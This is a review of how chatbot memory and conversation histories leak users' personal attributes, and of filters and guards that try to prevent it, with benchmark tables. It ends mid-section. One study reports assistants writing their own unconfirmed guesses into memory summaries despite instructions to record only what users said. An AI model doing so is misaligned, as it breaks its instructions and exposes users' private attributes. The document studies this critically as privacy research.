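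The weights keep related attributes, such as personal and household income, from counting twice. Each weight is proportional to 1/(1 + Σ r), where r measures how closely the attribute is related to each of the others, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). If two attributes determine each other and are unrelated to the rest, each gets half the normal weight, so guessing both counts as much as guessing one independent attribute.

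The table gives leakage after 80 sessions, in percent.

| Assistant's model | Memory consulted | Memory not consulted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60 | 55 |

Consulting memory added a modest six percentage points on average, or about one and a half attributes per user, to what the conversations already revealed. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because several attributes have only two possible values and are easy to guess, so the gap between the columns is more informative. The gap grew to nearly eight points with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same records.

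Early in the experiment, the version with memory sometimes leaked less than the version without it. Users wrote about an eighth fewer words when the assistant consulted its memory, probably because they had less to explain, so the record grew more slowly. With Qwen3.8-27B, memory reduced leakage for up to about half of the 80 sessions, so results from only the first 20 might have suggested that memory protects privacy.

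### How a hint becomes a fact

Memory increased leakage through a loop. In an invented example, a user asks how to eat properly when their shifts keep changing, and the assistant's summary mentions the changing shifts. Weeks later, the user asks for an exercise plan. The assistant consults its notes and suggests a shorter routine for mornings after a night on the ward. The user has never mentioned a ward, but the plan looks fine, so they ask about weekends without commenting on the detail. The next summary describes a hospital worker who wants to exercise. The assistant's guess is now in the record, and later replies can build on it. If the user does respond to the guess, perhaps by adding that it's a children's ward, the record becomes more precise.

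The timing of disclosures supports this explanation. In session 1, when the memory was still empty, users gave the exact value of an attribute in about 14% of their messages in both versions. In later sessions, the rates for opening messages were also similar, at 21.2% with memory and 20.5% without. The versions differed only in messages sent after the assistant had replied, at 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without.

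When the assistant had memory, 38.1% of its replies carried forward a personal detail from an earlier session. These replies stated the detail, asked the user to confirm it, or assumed it by giving advice that suits only people it applies to. Users affirmed 28% of the details the assistant mentioned, corrected 5%, and did neither for 66%. Despite instructions to record only what the user had said, about one in eight details in the summaries came only from the assistant.

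Memory mainly increased how often exact values appeared for details that users had previously only hinted at, from 0.7 to 1.5 of every 100 messages. For details they had never hinted at, the rate was 0.5 without memory and 0.6 with it. An assistant without memory also draws out information, by asking more open questions and making more unfounded assumptions than one with memory.

### Removing the assistant's mentions

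A mention might only prompt the user's next message, or it might start a chain in which a disclosure leads to a note, the note to another mention, and so on. To distinguish the two, the researchers continued the conversations from session 40 for ten more sessions while another model edited the assistant's replies. For one randomly chosen group of attributes, the model removed every mention. For a second group, it removed statements and confirmation questions but left presuppositions. It left all mentions of a third group unchanged.

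Users in the untouched group gave an exact value for the first time for 58 of every 1,000 attributes. This fell to 50 when the editing removed only explicit mentions and to 37 when it removed all mentions. Replaying single replies with and without their mentions had predicted a drop of about nine, but the actual drop was 21, or 2.3 times as large. Over the first five sessions, the actual drop was only 1.6 times the predicted one, so the effect built up as a chain would. All three groups came from the same conversations, so it is unlikely that the edited replies were merely shorter or less engaging.

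### Correcting the assistant, or refusing to answer

Few of the values carried forward were wrong, but the wrong ones tended to persist. Users corrected 31% of the wrong values and let nearly all the rest pass. Of those they let pass, 65% went into the new summary, and the model guessed 46% again at the next check.

A cautious user might try to say nothing about such attributes. To simulate this, the researchers told users not to state or confirm any of the 24 attributes and rejected messages that did. These users corrected only 3% of the wrong values, since a correction would itself disclose the attribute, and sometimes declined to discuss it.

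Declining to discuss a topic also revealed information about users. When the assistant mentioned health insurance, users without insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time and insured users 7% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a refusal therefore triples the odds that someone is uninsured. After a refusal, the model's next guess was right for 41% of uninsured users, compared with 27% when they hadn't refused. For insured users, accuracy fell from 90% to 71%, so the model mislabeled them more often. The pattern was similar for citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income.

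Claude determined when its characters would refuse to answer, so the refusal rates reflect a model's estimate of what people find sensitive. Real people may refuse to answer different questions. Someone who declined every sensitive question, whatever the true answer, would reveal nothing by refusing.

### What the remedies preserved

The researchers tested remedies on Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. One instructed the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about personal attributes unless the user raised them in the current conversation. Another used a model to rewrite messages or notes so that a reader could no longer infer the attributes. The researchers also rejected revealing messages, using filters stricter than a real service could run. Claude rated replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence with earlier conversations.

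| | Leakage (%) | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory not consulted | 53 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory consulted | 58 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Instruction to the assistant | 53 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| User's messages anonymised | 49 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Stored notes anonymised | 51 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Messages stating an attribute rejected | 53 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Messages hinting at an attribute also rejected | 47 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

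The instruction removed the extra leakage from memory and kept about three quarters of the gain in coherence. It costs almost nothing, so providers have little reason not to use it. But it doesn't reduce the 53% leakage that comes from the conversations themselves. Anonymising the messages reduced leakage further, to 49%, but lowered quality considerably. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which gives full marks for coherence only to replies that use what the user said earlier.

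Leakage here is measured from the stored notes. ChatGPT and Claude also keep the original chats until the user deletes them or they expire. Anonymising only the notes would therefore protect against someone who steals the notes, but not someone who obtains the chat history.

Leakage also depends on how the memory is designed. In a repeat of the experiment, with Mistral Small 4 playing the users, showing the assistant every past summary added 8 to 11 points of leakage, and a list of facts that software kept up to date added 10. Retrieving only the five most relevant summaries added 3 to 6 points, but also improved quality less. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concerns memory for agents that run partly on the user's device and partly in the cloud. Moving notes onto a device may mean fewer people can read them, but it would not by itself stop the loop.

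Dash and colleagues propose warning users before they send something revealing and suggesting a more impersonal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that more than 94% of their reworded queries avoided attributing sensitive information to the user. However, the reworded question still hints at why someone is asking, which is enough to start the loop.

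### Eight real participants

Simulated users may not react as people do. Claude also wrote the requests and rated the replies, although the main result held when Mistral Small 4 did both instead. To check the effect on people, the researchers recruited eight participants, who each held 30 sessions about their own lives. The assistant's access to memory switched on and off every five sessions. After each session, a model tried to infer eight attributes that the researchers had asked participants not to state directly.

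The model's first correct guess of an attribute came in a session with memory 31 times and in a session without memory seven times. All eight participants had more of these first correct guesses in sessions with memory, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. Participants did not challenge 80% of the assistant's mentions. For seven of the eight, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't recall stating.

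This is good evidence that the effect occurs outside simulation, but eight people are too few to estimate its size. Unlike most chatbot users, they were also trying not to reveal the attributes. The main experiment lasted only 80 sessions, and nobody has measured whether the gap keeps growing over years of use.

### What the recipients of an assistant's messages can infer

Assistants increasingly write to other people for their users, for example to book a hotel or reply to a colleague. An assistant that consults its memory to write these messages can pass on details from it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants share or withhold stored facts appropriately in settings such as a loan application. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that *CIMemories* counts only facts that the assistant states, and measures what a recipient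 could work out from the rest of the message.

Suppose an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and requests a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but the hotel staff can probably guess. A more discreet assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without giving a reason.

For each of ten invented people, Huang and colleagues stored 27 ordinary notes in an assistant's memory, then added three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, Judaism or financial distress. The assistant answered a routine request that it could fulfil without those records. Another model saw only the request and the reply and made three guesses at the attribute. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted this model's success rate without the three records in memory from its success rate with them.

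The table shows how often the assistant named the attribute and how often the other model inferred it, as a percentage of cases, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one instructing the assistant to protect the user's privacy.

| | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
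| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0 | 55.7 | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

With the privacy prompt, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but the recipient could still infer it in 16% to 25% of their cases. The prompt barely affected how well any of the assistants completed their tasks, which suggests that much of the remaining leakage is avoidable.

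These rates are higher than the risk from a single message because the assistant wrote five replies for each case, and one revealing reply was enough for the case to count. The recipient was also looking for a secret, which a hotel clerk usually isn't. But the model judged each reply separately, while a colleague who receives an assistant's messages for a year could combine a request for low-salt food in March with a mention of a clinic in June. Search services may also receive such details, since OpenAI states that ChatGPT can use what it remembers about a user, such as their location or diet, to refine its web searches.

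## Filters that check one message at a time

Many privacy tools for chatbots are *per-message filters*, which alter a user's message or show a warning before anything reaches the provider. They check each message without any record of earlier ones. To protect the user from the provider, a filter has to run somewhere the user trusts, usually on their own device, because a provider that does the filtering has already received the original message.

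### Masking what is on a list

Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines pattern matching with named-entity recognition. Pattern matching finds text with a predictable form, such as an email address or a card number. Named-entity recognition uses a trained language model to label the names of people, places and organisations, which have no fixed form. Presidio masks whatever it finds and leaves the rest of the message unchanged.

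*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio and 11 other tools on synthetic chatbot conversations, medical appointments and meetings, based on 100 profiles from US census data. GPT-4.1 then read the filtered texts and guessed each person's details. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, or enough quasi-identifiers to have a better than one-in-five chance of identifying the right person in the US. The table gives the percentage re-identified when the texts stated details plainly, stated them in an unusual form (such as slang or odd spacing), or only implied them.

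| | Plain | Unusual form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26 | 58 | 19 |

Presidio more than halved the risk from plainly written details but barely changed the risk from implied ones, a difference of about two people in a hundred. Azure did better, partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text. Presidio was much weaker outside English. In a smaller test with plainly written details, 48% of people remained identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese.

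Newer detectors are more accurate. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a model small enough to run in a web browser. It labels eight kinds of text, including names, addresses, private dates and passwords. On a standard synthetic benchmark, it found 98% of the personal data, and 94% of what it flagged was correct, for an F1 score of 0.96.

That score depends on the surrounding words. When a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before a phone number, the filter found 92% of the numbers, but without such a phrase it found 32%. In another test, the writer said that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later. The filter missed more of these numbers as the gap widened, so it can miss a distant clue even within one text. OpenAI warns users not to treat the tool as a guarantee of anonymity, and says that because of its training,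 the filter often leaves in context that isn't strongly linked to a person.

### Details that are not on the list

Most of what the invented hospital worker typed is context of this kind. The questions about night shifts, a ferry pass, twins and a brass band contain no name, number or address, so a list-based filter may pass all four unchanged. If the worker had named the hospital, the filter might have masked the name, but the mention of night shifts would have stayed.

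*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that this happens in real chats. The researchers ran Azure's PII detector on 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It found PII in over 70% of the queries, although WildChat's curators had already cleaned the data with Presidio. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic outside the usual PII categories, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One person asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing, and the detector flagged nothing.

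Neither figure measures exactly how often people disclose something about themselves. The detector counted the names of companies and fictional characters, and stories are one of the most common requests in WildChat. The service was also free and required no account, which may have attracted users with something to hide. But the cannabis question shows that a message can be sensitive without containing anything on the list.

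Later work has tested clues that become revealing only in combination. For example, a guest might ask an accommodation provider for a fridge that stays cold, meals with the carbohydrates listed and a juice box by the bed, which together suggest diabetes. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) contains 5,000 synthetic messages, each with a policy that states which facts the sender wants to hide from the recipient. It used a language model to check that each clue was weak alone and that each group of two to four clues was revealing.

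Presidio found 0.9% of the clues that the senders wanted to hide, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 0.1%. The messages contain no direct identifiers by design, so these scores don't reflect how well the tools detect such identifiers, which is their usual work. Detectors built to find subtler disclosures did better, but the best found only 27% of the clues.

General-purpose models were far more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.4 out of 100 on the benchmark's main measure, which rewards a detector for finding the whole group of clues, naming the fact they reveal and ignoring facts the sender is happy to share. But it runs on OpenAI's servers, so a user would have to send OpenAI the message before learning whether it was safe to share. The best model small enough to run on a home computer scored 24.2.

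Training closed this gap. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the smaller models, scored 7.7 before training and 79.8 after training on 3,500 of the benchmark's messages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.6 on the same test messages. The trained model would probably do less well on real messages, because the same process generated the training and test messages. Still, the result suggests that a private, local filter could learn to recognise implicit details within a message.

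### Sending a different request

Masking can make a message useless. A chatbot can't write much of a job application from a CV whose details have been blanked out. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) proposes using two language models to solve this. A small model on a computer the user trusts reads the original message and writes a new request without the private details. A stronger remote model answers that request. The small model then combines the answer with the original message, for example by putting the applicant's name and employers back into the letter.

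They tested this on real queries from WildChat, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one. The final answer was at least as good as the original ChatGPT answer for 85.5% of queries, while 7.5% of the private details reached the remote model. A language model judged the quality, and human raters agreed with it only about two-thirds of the time, so the 85.5% figure is approximate.

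The second figure covers the details that a redaction model had marked in each query, about three on average. Li and colleagues chose job applications, financial documents and quoted emails because people state names and companies outright in them. They also discarded every query that depended on earlier messages. The 7.5% is therefore weak evidence of how much a provider could infer from the rewritten requests, especially over months. Someone asking about a ferry pass still has to mention a ferry, or at least a commute, to get a useful answer.

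A filter can also replace each revealing detail with a truthful but vaguer one, such as "season ticket" for "ferry pass". INTACT, a system from 2024, has a language model propose several replacements for a revealing phrase and rank them by how abstract they are. The model then tries to guess the original phrase from each replacement, and INTACT keeps the most informative one for which the guess fails. On court judgments, this preserved more of the content than deleting the phrases, with only a slightly higher risk of re-identification.

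Vague wording hides a secret less well when the recipient can ask questions. In *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote replies for people with something to hide, such as an employee who needs time off for an interview at another company. A simulated recipient then asked two natural follow-up questions. After these questions, the share of secrets that an observer could recover exactly rose on average by 11.8 percentage points for vague replies, 8.3 points for replies that left the secret out, and 3.9 points for replies that gave a plausible false reason.

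The recipients in this experiment were bosses, friends and partners, but chatbots also ask follow-up questions. If a user asks about a "season ticket", the chatbot may ask which kind of transport they use. A false answer would hide the ferry, but the chatbot would then give advice about the wrong commute.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A filter can also find revealing details by trying to infer personal attributes from the message. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), one language model tries to infer the writer's age, occupation, location and five other attributes, and explains which words led to each guess. Another model rewrites those words. The two repeat this until the first model can infer nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

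They tested it on 426 Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words each. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the known attributes from the original texts and 66.3% from versions masked by Azure. After three rounds of rewriting, the figure fell to 45.3%, and after five rounds to 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote texts without the attacker's feedback, five rounds protected them less than two rounds with it.

The rewritten texts were also more useful than masked ones. In a study with 50 participants, they scored 0.89 out of 1 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's output. Each round with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

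Some of the remaining guesses are hard to prevent. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in only 1.3% of cases but the country in 46.1%. It also sometimes guessed correctly from a general topic, such as lipstick, that the writer was a woman, even after the rewriter had removed every direct reference to her sex. The rewriter would have to change the topic to prevent that guess.

This method also depends on the list of attributes it is given to look for. Krčo and colleagues tested it with four lists. When the list contained exactly the 15 kinds of detail in the test, only 2% of people remained identifiable from plainly written texts. With a random five of the 15, 44% did, and with Presidio's standard list, 56% did, which was no better than Presidio itself. The original method's eight attributes include occupation, which would probably catch the hospital nights, but not hobbies,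 so the brass band might well stay in.

### Warning the user before sending

Other tools leave the message unchanged and warn the user, who can then decide whether the chatbot needs a detail. Software often can't judge this. Mireshghallah and colleagues called for such warnings in 2024, and several groups have since worked on them. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a dataset of nearly 250,000 real queries with more than 150,000 marked phrases. An AI system decided whether each message revealed something private, picked out the exact words and wrote a short explanation. The researchers used the results to train small models that could run on a phone or laptop. The university calls the work preliminary and reports no test of whether people change their messages after a warning.

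*QuasiLeak-Bench* suggests that people depend heavily on the detector. Four reviewers looked for revealing groups of clues in 200 messages, first unaided and then with suggestions from Claude Opus 5. They scored 23.0 unaided and 53.7 with the suggestions, while Claude alone scored 60.1. The reviewers kept most of Claude's suggestions and seldom found what it had missed. They were researchers working on the benchmark, so an ordinary user in a hurry would probably notice even less.

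Warnings may also come too often. If a tool flagged about one message in three, as the model did in the donated ChatGPT histories, a user who sent a thousand messages would see over 300 warnings and would probably soon stop reading them. A tool could avoid this by warning only about the most revealing messages, but it would have to identify them.

### Why better detection is not enough

A per-message filter can fail because it doesn't recognise an implicit detail, or because it keeps no record of the details in earlier messages. Better detectors fix only the first problem. A perfect detector would recognise every clue and calculate how many of the region's million residents it fits. The table applies such a detector to the hospital worker, blocking any message that fits fewer than 1,000 residents. It assumes, as before, that one in five of the night staff take the ferry.

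| Message about | Expected number who fit this message alone | Expected number who fit all messages so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital nights | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ferry commute | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| School-age twins | 10,000 | 20 |
| Brass band | 2,000 | 0.04 |

The detector passes all four messages, because even the one about the brass band fits 2,000 people. A filter that tracked how many people fit all the messages so far would have stopped the one about the twins, which cuts the group from 2,000 to 20. Lowering the limit for single messages wouldn't help, and raising it would block many harmless questions. The two messages about the clinic appointment are even harder to catch, since neither alone reveals anything about which session the patient attends.

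The main tests of these filters do not measure how well they prevent personal details from accumulating across messages. RAT-Bench and QuasiLeak-Bench use single documents, and PAPILLON's test uses single queries, so a filter can score high on any of them without protecting against accumulation at all. Systems such as CAMP and Privacy Guard try to add the record of earlier messages that these filters lack.

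### Giving the rewriter the whole history

An attacker-guided rewriter can read a whole history instead of one message at a time, which lets the simulated attacker combine the ferry with the twins and flag both. This could in principle fix both failures, and there is good evidence that it helps with interviews.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 of Anthropic's published interviews in which an AI agent had already identified the speaker or narrowed the field to a few people. Their system, AURA, first uses a model with web search to find which details in each transcript could identify the speaker, instead of relying on a fixed list. It then finds the revealing passages by rewriting the text until an attacker can no longer infer those details. Finally, it writes several replacements for each passage and chooses the one that reveals least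 or, if there is a tie, the one that loses the least useful content.

They attacked the results with three different models that could search the web. The table gives the range across these attackers.

| Protection | People re-identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Masking named entities | 26–40 |
| The rewriter by Staab and colleagues | 10–12 |
| AURA with details chosen for each transcript | 0–7 |

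AURA kept 72% to 76% of the useful information, measured as pairs of facts that link a person's background to something they said. Researchers studying the interviews would lose about a quarter of these links, which may be acceptable for a published dataset, especially if the alternative is not to publish it. But each text was a single interview, and a history of a thousand messages would contain many more combinations of facts to check.

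Live chats are harder to protect because the user has already sent the earlier messages. By September, the provider already has the messages that mention the hospital, the ferry and the twins, and the rewriter can change only the question about the march. It could replace the brass band with "a group of musicians", but that would remove information the chatbot needs to write for the right instruments. Hiding a detail works best before it becomes identifying, but at that point neither the user nor the filter can predict which other details will follow.

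Rereading the entire history with each new message also means that, over 1,000 messages of equal length, a filter reads about 500,000 messages instead of the 1,000 it would read by checking each one separately. Every extra round of attack and rewriting adds to this. A running summary of what the user has revealed would require much less reading, but the filter could then miss anything the summary left out.

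A private version would need to run on the user's own device, since sending the whole history to a remote rewriter would expose what the user wants to protect. AURA doesn't fully meet this condition, because even the versions that rewrite with downloadable models used DeepSeek with web search to choose which details to protect, and searching for an unusual combination of details can reveal who someone is.

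### One tool for every use

Ganesh, More and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that no single filter can suit everything people do with a chatbot. For their review, they started with 228 papers from four surveys and kept the 31 that deal with the privacy of what users send. Eighteen of the 31 don't discuss when their protection might fail, and 25 aren't designed for any particular use. All 11 privacy tools they found are for general chatbot use. Four clean or disguise the user's messages, and most of the others run a model locally.

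The count of 18 is slightly unfair because it includes papers that mainly study attacks, such as *Beyond Memorization*, the 2023 study of Reddit profiles. The 31 papers also cover methods other than filters, such as encryption. Still, users can't choose sensibly between tools if the makers don't explain where the tools fail.

They mainly argue that different people need protection from different things. They imagine three users. Tao wants help with the English in casual emails and would like to leave out unnecessary identifying details, so a simple filter works well. Avery is planning a marathon and worries about targeted advertising. Removing Avery's name does little good, because advertisers want to know about the training plan and diet. Sasha summarises confidential company documents, where the secret may be a sales figure that no list of personal data includes.

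A more adaptable tool could ask users what they want to hide and from whom, but users would then have to understand which details reveal it. Ganesh and colleagues see this conflict between ease of use and adaptability as permanent, which may be too pessimistic. The policies in *QuasiLeak-Bench* state what each sender wants to hide from each type of recipient, and a small trained model followed them fairly well. However, experts wrote those policies, and there were only 20 kinds of situation.

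Ganesh and colleagues warn that an imperfect filter may give people a false sense of security and lead them to share more. They don't measure whether this happens, and it would have to happen quite often to outweigh the benefit of removing direct identifiers and make the filter worse than having no filter. Direct identifiers remain common in chats, and a reader who finds a full name or an email address doesn't need to infer anything. Removing them also makes a more determined attacker's work a little harder, as masking named entities did in the synthetic interviews about AI at work.

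Filters are good at this narrower task. When Krčo and colleagues put one plainly written direct identifier in each text, GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt missed only 1% of them. But rare misses add up over a long history. If a filter misses 1% of direct identifiers and its errors are independent, a history with 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one remaining after filtering.

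## Guards that follow the whole conversation

A *conversation-level guard* keeps a record of what earlier messages have revealed and uses it to decide what to do with the next one. It could stop the invented hospital worker's question about twins, which a per-message filter would let through. Researchers and companies have proposed several such guards since late 2025. These guards sit between the user and the provider, usually on the user's own computer or an employer's server. Most tests so far have used synthetic prompts or short synthetic conversations.

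### Condensing and splitting the conversation

*Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (Langiu, 2026) describes a guard for organisations whose staff use commercial chatbots. A small language model on the organisation's own hardware reads the whole conversation and rewrites each request before it leaves the organisation. It splits a large request into smaller tasks, each containing only the information it needs. It also condenses the earlier conversation into a short summary and includes only the most recent and relevant parts in the next request.

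The local model also checks for what Langiu calls emergent leakage, facts that a reader could piece together from a long session although no message states them. A router then sends each task to a destination that suits its risk. Harmless tasks can go to a free public service. Riskier ones can go to a commercial provider with a confidentiality agreement, or to a data centre in a suitable jurisdiction such as the EU. The riskiest stay on machines that the organisation controls.

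Splitting tasks could reduce accumulation directly. If the hospital worker's question about the ferry went to one company and the question about twins to another, neither company would have both details unless they shared data. But Langiu tested splitting only for its effect on cost. In 118 requests about long system logs, the local model found the cause of a fault and translated it, and the cloud model received only the final task of writing an email. The cloud bill was $0.16, compared with a projected $6.71 for sending everything.

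### Planted secrets

Langiu tested for leaks by planting fake secrets, such as medical data, National Insurance numbers and access keys, in synthetic prompts and checking whether they remained after the local model rewrote the text. The first test used Qwen 2.5 7B as the local model, with 40 prompts containing 140 secrets. The model shortened the prompts enough to cut the cloud bill by 47.6%, but all 40 still contained at least one secret.

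In a second test with 1,000 prompts, the same model cut the bill by 45% and left in 420 of 3,250 secrets (12.9%). All 420 were keys and network addresses, not personal data, and appeared in long server logs of the kind an employee might paste in without editing. The model missed about a third of the secrets in those logs.

Langiu does not explain why the model missed personal secrets in the first test and caught every one in the second. The two tests used different hardware and software, so the results may depend heavily on the set-up. A larger model did not always do better. On 50 of the prompts with long logs, a 30-billion-parameter model left in 117 of 215 secrets, while a 70-billion-parameter model left in 3 of 250. Langiu concludes that an organisation also needs a pattern-matching scanner, which is an ordinary per-message filter.

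None of this measures what a reader could infer from many messages together. A program can search outgoing text for an access key, but not for a pregnancy that a reader could infer from six harmless messages, because no single string reveals it. Langiu's test plan included long conversations from which a model might infer a secret, but the published results do not cover them. The benefit across a 15-turn conversation is a theoretical projection.

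### Why a shorter prompt may be no safer

Langiu argues that saving money and protecting privacy are the same operation, and offers a theorem to support this. According to the theorem, rewriting a prompt reduces the exposed sensitive information by at least γ(1 − k), where γ is the average density of sensitive information in the original and k is the length of the rewritten prompt divided by the length of the original. Cutting a prompt in half should therefore remove at least half of its sensitive information.

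The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that a local model tends to discard sensitive details because the task seldom needs them. If the model discards greetings and repetition instead, the prompt gets shorter but still contains the sensitive details. The first test does not strictly refute the inequality, because the model may have removed other secrets from the same prompts. But the bill fell by almost half even though every case leaked, so a lower bill clearly does not show that a prompt is safe.

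Personal histories are a particularly bad case for the theorem. A one-sentence summary of the hospital worker's chats, like a note in an assistant's memory, could keep every detail that singles out the writer.

Condensing the conversation helps against someone who obtains only the latest request, which would otherwise contain the full history. A provider that kept the earlier requests still has everything in them.

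### CAMP's running score

Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes a guard that calculates a score for everything a user has disclosed in a session. Presidio, the free detection tool, searches each message for listed types of personal data, with extra patterns for salaries, account numbers and street addresses. A registry on the trusted side stores each type it finds, the exact words and the turn in which they first appeared. The software then draws a graph that links every type to every other type in the session, and calculates:

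Score = Σᵥ w(v) × (1 + 0.3 × deg(v))

Here w(v) is the weight of type v, and deg(v) is the number of other types linked to it. An organisation weighs 0.30, a location 0.50, a name or a salary 0.60, an email address 0.80, a medical condition 0.85 and a date of birth 0.90. A US social security number or a credit card has the maximum weight, 1.00.

A name alone scores 0.60. If the user then mentions a location, each of the two types has one link, and the score is (0.60 + 0.50) × 1.3 = 1.43. If the user also mentions an employer, each of the three types has two links, and the score rises to (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.30) × 1.6 = 2.24, above the 2.0 threshold Panjwani uses for the main results.

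At that point CAMP rewrites the whole conversation with invented names, cities, employers and salaries, using the same substitute each time a value appears. The chatbot receives this version, and CAMP puts the real values back into the chatbot's reply before the user reads it. The list of substitutes never leaves the trusted side, and CAMP deletes it when the session ends. CAMP never sends a few types of data, such as social security and bank account numbers, regardless of the score.

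Putting the real values back can fail when the chatbot calculates with a substitute. Suppose CAMP changes a salary of £40,000 to £46,000, and the user asks what 10% of it is. The chatbot answers £4,600. This figure is not on the list of substitutes, so CAMP doesn't replace it, and the user sees £4,600 instead of £4,000.

### Four synthetic conversations

Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the final score and when the rewriting started at each of three thresholds.

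| Conversation | Turns | Start at 1.5 | Start at 2.0 | Start at 2.5 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 8 | Turn 4 | Turn 4 | Turn 4 | 6.82 |
| Hiring | 7 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | 9.25 |
| Finance | 8 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | 8.03 |
| General | 10 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 5 | 7.48 |

Panjwani reports that CAMP exposed no real personal data in any of the tests, while Presidio on its own exposed three to six types of personal data in each. The replies stayed coherent, and the user saw no invented names.

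The comparison with Presidio is hard to interpret. CAMP uses Presidio to find personal details, and Presidio normally masks a name or an email address as soon as it finds one. Using Presidio alone would therefore hide those details earlier than CAMP does. The main reason to wait is that the chatbot can give better answers with real details, but the experiment doesn't measure how much better.

The zero-exposure figure cannot cover the whole conversation either, only the requests sent after CAMP began rewriting messages. In the general conversation, the score at turn 3 was at least 1.5 but below 2.0. No single type of personal data weighs more than 1, so the user must have disclosed at least two types by then. CAMP sends messages unchanged while the score is below the threshold, so with the threshold set at 2.0, the chatbot received those disclosures unmasked.

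Some of the reported scores also don't match the formula. Panjwani lists five types for the healthcare conversation: name, location, date of birth, medical condition and email address. Their weights add up to 3.65, and the multiplier for five linked types is 2.2, so the score should be 8.03, not the reported 6.82. Replacing the medical condition with an organisation in the formula gives exactly 6.82. Perhaps the detector found a clinic's name and missed the diagnosis, since the extra patterns Panjwani describes don't include one for illnesses. The six types listed for the general conversation should score 9.13, not 7.48.

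### What the score counts

The graph links every type in a session to every other, so each of n types has n − 1 links. The formula therefore reduces to the sum of the weights multiplied by 1 + 0.3(n − 1), and the graph adds no information beyond the number of types. The table shows the results for some combinations at the threshold of 2.0.

| Details found in the session | Score | Does CAMP rewrite? |
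|---|---|---|
| Name, location | 1.43 | No |
| Name, email address | 1.82 | No |
| Name, medical condition | 1.89 | No |
| Name, date of birth | 1.95 | No |
| Name, location, employer | 2.24 | Yes |
| Location, employer, salary | 2.24 | Yes |
| Hospital nights, ferry, twins, brass band | 0 | No |

A user can give a full name and a diagnosis, and both will reach the provider unchanged. A guard should hide a direct identifier immediately, whatever the total.

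The score also doesn't depend on how many people fit a detail. A capital city of nine million and a village of 300 both count as one location and add the same amount, although the village narrows the search 30,000 times further, or about 15 bits more. A second location adds nothing because the registry already contains that type, so a user who mentions a home town, a workplace across the water and a parent's village has the same score as one who mentions only the town.

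The hospital worker may score zero, because Presidio may find nothing in the four questions. Panjwani acknowledges this limit with the example of a user who describes a workplace without naming the employer, and suggests adding a local model that can infer such details. That would be a substantial change, because CAMP would then need weights for details such as a brass band.

### Messages that have already left

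Rewriting the conversation changes what later requests contain, but the provider may have kept the earlier ones. Panjwani assumes an adversary who can read the logs of all requests. This adversary would see the opening messages twice, first with the real names and later with the invented ones, and could compare the two versions to work out which invented name replaced which real one. The rewriting therefore helps the adversary reverse the substitutions for anything the user disclosed before the threshold.

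A guard that waits for a threshold is especially likely to act too late for attributes that a model can infer early, such as gender and country in the donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied. It may still act in time to hide a user's employer.

CAMP also starts each session with an empty registry. If the hospital worker had mentioned a town in January, an employer in March and a salary in June, each session would score at most 0.60, even though the provider could combine the chats under one account.

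### Replacing details from the first message

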